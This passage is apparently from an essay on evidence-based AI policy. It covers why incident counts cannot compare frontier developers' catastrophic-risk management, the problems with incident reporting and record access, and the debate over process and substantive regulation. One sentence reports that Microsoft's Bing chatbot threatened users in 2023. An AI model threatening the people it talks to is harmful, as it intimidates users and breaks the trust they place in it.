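It is tempting to skip all this and count incidents. For serious harm, the numbers are discouraging.

Suppose 10 per cent of firms have a serious AI incident each year, and better risk management halves that to 5 per cent. Even to detect an improvement this large, a study would need about 430 firms in each group, with and without the better risk management. If the rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, each group needs about 4,700. A study of twelve frontier developers, split into two groups of six, would take more than 70 years to detect even the first of these improvements.

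A clean record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose twelve developers go three years without a catastrophic incident, for a total of 36 developer-years. If each developer's true yearly rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^36, which falls to 5 per cent only when *p* reaches about 8 per cent. So by the usual 5 per cent standard, the record can't rule out a rate of about one catastrophe a year among the twelve. Lowering the limit on *p* to 1 per cent would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 25 years for these twelve. Even this assumes that the developers' failures are independent, but they use similar methods and could share a fault.

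The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. By the same calculation, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per launch.

Incident counts work much better for frequent harms. A bank refuses thousands of applicants a year, and a chatbot may give bad advice every day. Counts also work for near misses, which are failures that someone caught in time. If firms record an average of five near misses a year and a new control halves that, about ten firms per group might be enough to detect the difference, though near misses come in clusters, so the number would be higher in practice. A fall in near misses suggests a lower risk of catastrophe only if the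 two have similar causes.

An incident can also refute a claim of safety more easily than a lack of incidents can confirm one. If every developer correctly estimated its yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 36 developer-years would be about 0.4 per cent, so a single catastrophe would make the estimates very hard to believe.

Counts can therefore show whether common harms are rising or falling, and individual reports can show which controls failed, but they can't show whether one frontier developer manages catastrophic risk better than another. Planting flaws and studying single decisions are more promising ways to make that comparison, though neither measures harm.

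### Rules on incident reporting and access

Better reporting can make safety look worse, so even the counts that researchers can feasibly collect are hard to interpret. Suppose a law halves the share of firms with an incident from 10 to 5 per cent, but also raises the share of incidents that firms report from 40 to 80 per cent. The share of firms with a recorded incident stays at 4 per cent, and the law appears to have had no effect.

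Current incident records are far from good enough to correct for this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reportable incidents have no shared definition, databases use incompatible fields, and reporting is largely voluntary outside the European Union (California now requires frontier developers to report critical incidents). Voluntary databases tend to collect the cases that attract publicity. Only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response.

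Researchers would need a common definition of an incident, in use before the duty they want to evaluate takes effect. They would also need a denominator, such as the number of systems in use or decisions made, because 20 incidents at a company with a million users is a much lower rate than 20 at a company with a thousand. In each report, the company should state which control failed and what it changed afterwards. If regulators worry about getting too many reports, they could ask for a short form for near misses and a full investigation of only a random sample.

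The designs that depend on company records also need rules on access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* collects proposals for keeping outside assessors independent, including pooled funding, assignments that a regulator rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The right to publish would matter most to academics, who have little use for records they can't write about. Researchers could work with sensitive records in a secure setting and take out only results that someone outside the company has checked for confidential details.

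Access to a company's records doesn't help researchers if the records don't exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Only a duty to keep records would change that, and it would have to be in place before the research began.

### Should policy wait for the evidence?

These studies take time, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

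The case for waiting for evidence is strongest when a rule is costly or hard to reverse. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. This is reasonable, because if a government makes every bank set up an AI risk committee and the committees achieve nothing, the banks will have used money and attention that could have gone into testing their models. Supporters of this approach also want regulators to look at marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Otherwise a rule might burden AI developers without making anyone safer.

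Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than diffuse ones, and there is no data on unprecedented harms. Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history justifies suspicion of some people who ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

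Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence.

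They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Advocates of evidence-based policy have also called for companies to disclose more about their safety practices, for monitoring of harm after release, and for legal protection of outside researchers. Some want governments to agree in advance which findings should trigger which rules, so that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on a plan. The two sides still differ mainly on how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or sell.

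The sample sizes support Casper and colleagues on that question, at least for catastrophic risks. If a government waited for incident counts to show that frontier developers' precautions were inadequate, it would wait decades or find out from a catastrophe. To act sooner, it would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss. That reason for acting on weaker evidence doesn't apply to lending or hiring, where good studies are feasible within a few years.

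Casper and colleagues underestimate the cost of process rules, though. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is fair for a form that a few large developers fill in. An annual independent assessment costs much more, and once companies have hired staff and consultants to carry it out, a legislature may find it hard to abolish the requirement.

Legislators could reduce that danger by building the evaluation into the law. They could require only record-keeping for the first year or two, to collect figures, then phase in the more demanding duties, with a lottery deciding which firms go first. The delay may be too long for a risk that could turn catastrophic within that time. For most uses of AI it would be worth accepting, because researchers can't go back and collect the figures once every firm is covered.
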